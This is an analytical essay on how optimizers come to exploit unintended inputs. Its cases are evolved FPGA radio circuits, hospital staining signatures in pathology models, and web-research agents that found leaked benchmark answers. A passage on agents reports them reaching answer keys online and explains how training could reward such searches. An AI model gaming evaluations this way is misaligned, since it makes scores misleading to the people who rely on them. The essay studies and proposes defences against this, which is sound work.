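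A few researchers have returned to evolving circuits on physical chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, provided an open-source platform and evolved circuits that produced pulses or maximized a signal's amplitude. They also tested how well evolved circuits worked when the temperature changed or when they were moved to another chip. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes repeating Thompson's experiment on a newer chip. Both projects extend the work on unusual uses of a chip's physics, but neither set out to evolve a sensor. Whitley and colleagues' amplitude task would be a good place to look for one, because a reward for amplitude first favoured the radio circuits.

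One reason for the shortage may be that engineers want circuits that work in any room. In 1998 Layzell described Thompson's plan to test each circuit on several chips at different temperatures, so that evolution would favour circuits that worked on all of them. Testing in several laboratories would similarly have eliminated a circuit that relied on one laboratory's PCs. Researchers may also have evolved other accidental sensors, mistaken them for failed runs and never published them.

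## What follows when an optimizer is not limited to designed inputs

Iron threads and transistor switches have little in common, but the same explanation covers the new sensors that people have reported in both. It combines Pask's account of how a receptor forms with Bird and Layzell's conditions for a new sensor, and it has five steps:

1. The reward depends only on results, not on how the system gets them.
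2. The system is physically open to variables that its specification leaves out.
3. Some of these variables carry information about what earns a reward.
4. The system varies, and some of its variants respond to these variables.
5. Selection strengthens whatever earns more reward, including these responses.

The system then comes to depend on something its designer never listed as an input. This can happen without the system searching for a new input or the trainer intending it to use one, though every step in the process can fail.

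### Where the argument can fail

A trainer can judge the method as well as the result. Layzell's 60-hertz threshold did this on a small scale, keeping out mains hum but not the radio signals. Such a rule excludes only the methods its author has thought of or can recognize on inspection.

Engineers can also make a system much less sensitive to its surroundings. A common type of digital chip reads any input below 0.8 volts as 0 and any input above 2 volts as 1. If a stray signal adds 10 millivolts to an input of 0.2 volts, the chip still reads 0, so the disturbance doesn't reach the rest of the circuit.

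In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin (2022) argue that one piece of material often does several jobs, as when a spider's web catches prey and also picks up sound. They note that evolved digital circuits can exploit the electromagnetic properties of their material. In hardware evolution, the search can rearrange the circuit itself, whereas training an ordinary computer program changes only numbers in memory, so a stray voltage has little chance of becoming useful.

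An outside variable may carry no information about the reward, or only information the system already has. If a thermometer already gives the exact temperature of a tank, a controller gains nothing by also responding to the sound of the heater. Unintended inputs should therefore matter most where the intended ones are poor or hard to use. Layzell's circuits were an extreme case, because they had no intended signal input and transistors alone rarely oscillate.

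The right variation may never occur. Suppose a useful response needs three separate changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and having only one or two of them brings no reward. All three will then appear together about once in a billion attempts. The argument is much stronger when a slight response already brings a slight reward, as Pask assumed for his threads.

Selection may fail to strengthen a useful response because the response's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, because chance eliminates it early, or because a better one displaces it.

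### A two-point advantage

Suppose a large population of controllers has to guess which of two equally likely states a machine is in. Most guess blindly and are right 50% of the time. A few have a faint unintended coupling to the machine, perhaps through vibration in the bench, and are right 52% of the time. In each round, each type reproduces in proportion to its success.

If the coupled controllers have a share *p*, their share in the next round is

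p′ = 0.52p / [0.52p + 0.50(1 − p)]

The odds, p/(1 − p), are easier to follow. Each round multiplies them by 0.52/0.50 = 1.04, a rise of 4%. A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a share of half means odds of 1 to 1, so the number of rounds needed is

n = ln 99 / ln 1.04 ≈ 117

| Round | Share with the coupling | Average score of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.02% |
| 50 | 7% | 50.13% |
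| 100 | 34% | 50.68% |
| 117 | 50% | 51.00% |
| 200 | 96% | 51.93% |

Selection can favour a coupling too faint for ordinary inspection to find. By round 117 the coupling has spread to half the population, but the average score has risen by only one point. An engineer testing a single coupled controller would need about 4,900 trials to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that it did better than guessing.

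Luck matters more in a small population. If each round draws 100 new controllers at random from the previous 100, in proportion to success, a single coupled controller has about an 8% chance of eventually taking over, and otherwise its line dies out. That is still about eight times the chance of a controller with no advantage.

The spread also stops if the coupling makes a controller wrong two percentage points more often for some other reason, because that cancels its advantage. Competition can reverse the spread. If a new type uses the intended input and is right 60% of the time, its numbers relative to the coupled type grow by about 15% a round. Starting from one for every 99 coupled controllers, it would be as common as they are after 32 rounds. The unintended coupling could then survive only in controllers that also use the intended method, and these might do better than controllers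 that use either one alone.

Neural networks usually learn differently, so the figure of 117 rounds does not apply to them. Training gradually adjusts the connection strengths of one network in the direction that reduces its errors. If responding to a faint signal reduces those errors even slightly, training will tend to strengthen that response too.

### What the designer cannot infer

If the argument holds, a designer's list of intended inputs does not limit what the system responds to. Pask went further, writing that a specialized observer, who keeps to one set of variables, will nearly always be ignorant of what the system is sensing at any moment. He said a recursive argument would prove this but did not give it. "Nearly always" seems too strong, because Bird and Layzell worked out what their radio was receiving and roughly how, though only after an oscilloscope had given them a reason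 to look.

If the intended variable and an unintended one always change together during training, a system can use either and get the same score, so a good score does not show which one it used. More training data of the same kind will not separate the two variables. The designer has to find or create cases in which one changes without the other.

Having built the system is not much help in understanding it. Bird and Di Paolo discuss the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's law of downhill synthesis and uphill analysis, which holds that building something with complicated behaviour is easier than working out how it works. An optimizer makes the building easier still, since nobody has to choose the mechanism.

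A system that relies on a signal from its surroundings may also lose that signal when it leaves the place where it developed. Layzell's radio circuits would have had nothing to amplify in a room without a similar radio signal. No one could have detected this problem from the circuits' scores, because every test had taken place in the same laboratory.

### When an unplanned input is welcome

Sometimes an unplanned input is what the designer hopes for. For example, a controller for a chemical plant might learn to respond to a pump's vibration, which nobody thought to list as an input but which changes several minutes before the pump overheats. This early warning has a physical cause, so it will also work in other plants with the same pump. Pask wanted this kind of controller. Bird and Di Paolo quote his description of one that learns the best "and not necessarily invariant sensory inputs to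 accept as being events".

Surprising behaviour can even be the goal. Bird and colleagues proposed using systems that build their own sensors to make interactive artworks that behave in novel ways. An artwork that starts responding to visitors' footsteps has not failed, even if the artist expected it to respond to their voices.

An unplanned input is useful only if its connection with success persists wherever the system will work and using it is compatible with what the designer wants. Layzell's radio circuits met neither condition. They depended on nearby PCs, and even if every laboratory had the same PCs, a circuit that amplifies an outside signal is no use to someone who needs an oscillator.

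A dependence can be reliable and still defeat the purpose of the person who set the task. A student who copies from an accurate answer sheet will do well in every exam where the sheet is available, but the marks no longer measure what the student knows.

Bird and Layzell acknowledge that constraining the optimizer can make evolved circuits easier to understand, but they warn that it may also remove the advantages of unconventional designs, including new sensors. Giving up these advantages is probably worthwhile for a medical device, but it would defeat the purpose of an experiment like Pask's.

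### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Bird and Layzell compare their radio with Pask's ear and use Cariani's theory to describe both. The argument extends to present AI models only by analogy, and the part about physical openness mostly does not apply to them. A neural network that receives a fixed grid of pixels is only syntactically adaptive in Cariani's terms, because it can't develop a sensor for sound however long it trains.

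The pixels may still contain information that nobody meant the network to use. This effect has been well measured in pathology, where hospitals stain thin slices of tissue and scan them. Differences in dyes, procedures and scanners leave a recognizable signature in the image. A pathology foundation model is a large network, trained on many such images, that turns each new image into a list of numbers, which other programs use for tasks such as detecting tumours.

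Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 of these models. Their main test used 20,400 small images of tissue. They classified each image by a majority vote among the images from other slides that the model represented with the most similar numbers. The vote distinguished tumour from normal tissue with an accuracy of 93–99%, averaged over the classes, and identified the hospital with an accuracy of 91–100%.

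They also tested a control model trained on ordinary photographs, and the hospital could be identified from its numbers 91.2% of the time. A general-purpose model can therefore detect the signature without being trained specifically on tissue. All 20 pathology models did at least slightly better than the control, and many were above 98%. That would be expected if their training had strengthened the response to the signature, though the models also differ in size and design. Grisi and colleagues point out that this kind of training rewards a model for capturing any recurring structure, and a hospital's staining recurs just as tissue types do.

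A program does not necessarily rely on all the information its data contain. Suppose that 90% of the images from one hospital show cancer, compared with 10% of an equal number from another. A program could classify 90% of these images correctly by recognizing only the hospital, without detecting any signs of cancer. At a third hospital, where half of the images show cancer, it would do no better than chance.

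Grisi and colleagues measured how far real programs rely on the signature by training simple classifiers on the models' numbers and making the hospital an increasingly good predictor of the diagnosis in the training data. They also tried this with four models that process whole slides of prostate tissue. On slides from the hospitals used in training, the classifiers lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance performance, averaged over the different strengths of the false link between hospital and diagnosis.

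In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested the model Phikon-v2 on five cancer types from five hospitals. Simple classifiers trained on the model's outputs identified the hospital 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. In a separate analysis, the team classified images by their nearest neighbours and examined the errors. In more than 95% of these, the closest image of the wrongly chosen type came from the same hospital as the misclassified image, compared with about 20% if the hospital had made no difference. This is good evidence that the hospital signature caused many of the errors.

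The damage is not inevitable. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that most combinations of model and method lost accuracy on whole slides as the false link became stronger, but two models, CONCH and KEEP, held up well on a set of breast cancer slides. The method of combining information from different parts of a slide also affected accuracy. An optimizer can exploit an unintended signal in the input, but how much the finished system uses it depends on what else is available.

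### Agents that find the answers

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Its designer chooses the tools, but the agent's actions determine much of the information it gets through them. It can therefore obtain inputs that nobody planned for, without any change to its hardware.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that research a question on the web before answering it. They gave the agents medical questions from six public test sets meant to measure reasoning, and checked whether the agents had come across the answers online. Most of their experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could inspect in full.

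In MedMCQA, an older set based on medical exams, the agent came across the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. In MedXpertQA, it came across only 23 of 2,450, or about 1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that older sets are more exposed because exam-preparation sites and forums have had longer to copy them. Another agent, Gemini Deep Research, also opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another exam-based set.

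Finding the answer helped, but less reliably than the paper's summary suggests. In the main group of MedMCQA questions, the agent was right 97.5% of the time when it found a leaked answer, and 84.4% of the time when its search results included suspicious addresses but it found neither the question nor the answer. Wang and colleagues write that accuracy after a leak exceeded 95% however hard the medical task was, but in their own results for MedXpertQA, the agent answered only 16 of 22 such questions correctly (73%).

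Most of the benefit of searching seems to have been legitimate. Web access raised the agent's MedMCQA score by about 15 points, from 72.5% to 87.3%. If the leaks raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 97.5% on all 507 affected questions, they would account for about 3 of those points. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, but that figure comes from a set of 149 questions, where 4% is six questions.

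The agent used its search tool to get information that the test was supposed to withhold. Its designers had given it that tool, so it did not acquire a new sensor in Cariani's sense. The same search would be proper if a doctor were using the agent and wanted the right answer, however the agent found it.

The experiment also lacks the argument's last step, since Wang and colleagues were testing the agents and did not reward them for finding answers online. A developer could accidentally supply that step by training an agent on public questions, leaving it connected to the web and rewarding every correct answer. Training would then favour searches that led to an answer key.

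An agent with access to equipment could go further by switching on a camera or ordering a laboratory measurement, which would give it information that none of its original inputs carried. This would be closer to what Cariani had in mind, although the agent would be choosing a ready-made sensor rather than growing one, as Pask's threads were supposed to do.

### Tests for unintended channels

One precaution is to vary the surroundings during training. Bird and Layzell observe that organisms develop general solutions only where their environment varies greatly, and the same should be true of circuits. Suppose the controllers with the faint coupling train in ten rooms, and the coupling helps in only one. Their average success falls from 52% to 50.2%, and their odds rise by 0.4% a round instead of 4%. They now need about 1,150 rounds to reach half the population.

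Variation has slowed the coupling's spread tenfold without stopping it, although a penalty of only 0.2 percentage points would now cancel the coupling's advantage. Variation also has no effect on coupling to a signal that all the rooms share, such as the 50-hertz mains hum that ten laboratories in Britain would all have.

Shielding is meant to keep the signal out altogether. An earthed metal box can block radio waves but not vibration. Filters on the mains supply can fail too, since some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron. For AI agents, Wang and colleagues recommend isolated environments where the agent cannot reach the test answers. This works best for tasks that don't need the live web, because an agent completely cut off from the web can't be tested on web research.

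A more specific test is to remove a suspected signal and see whether performance falls. Anthropic did this when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. An improved detection system had flagged 11 unintended solutions in a run that used several agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The rerun showed how often the model had needed the leaks, which detection alone could not show.

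The result depends on finding the signals. In a run with a single agent, the improved system flagged three unintended solutions that Anthropic's original system had missed. When Wang and colleagues checked their detector against human judgements on one set of questions, it caught 83.3% of the leaked answers.

Removing a signal completely can also be difficult. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study of 20 pathology models in which Kömen and colleagues standardized the images' colours and applied a statistical correction to the models' numbers. Performance still dropped from one hospital to another. Part of the signal may have survived both treatments, or the hospitals may have differed in some other way.

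A system might also switch to another route when it loses its usual one. Pask expected a trained network to keep older, cruder mechanisms that could become active again in adverse conditions. If he was right, an experimenter could block an unintended channel that the network was using, see no drop in performance and wrongly conclude that the network had never used it.

Bird and Layzell used the reverse of this test on a circuit that worked only while an oscilloscope was connected to it. They simulated the circuit with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, and it worked. This confirmed that the oscilloscope had been contributing resistance, which unplugging it could not have shown on its own, but the test relied on their already knowing which instrument to replace.

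Moving the system elsewhere changes many conditions at once, including some that nobody has listed. If it stops working, the designer learns that something at the old site mattered, but not what. A system that uses no unintended signal can also perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. Grisi and colleagues make this point about hospitals absent from the training data, where a fall in accuracy may reflect both reliance on the signature and ordinary difficulty with new images.

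None of these methods can test specifically for a variable that nobody has thought of. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure requires a label for each suspected influence, so it cannot detect one that the researchers did not specify. Moving to another site may expose an unknown influence by luck, but only if the influence differs between the two sites.

Testing at many sites gives weaker assurance but does not require a list of variables. If a system works at 20 sites chosen at random from all the places where it might operate, the designer can be 95% confident that it would fail at no more than about 14% of those places. This assurance covers unknown variables too, but only while the sites stay as they were during the tests, so it would not have covered someone replacing the PCs near one of Layzell's radio circuits.
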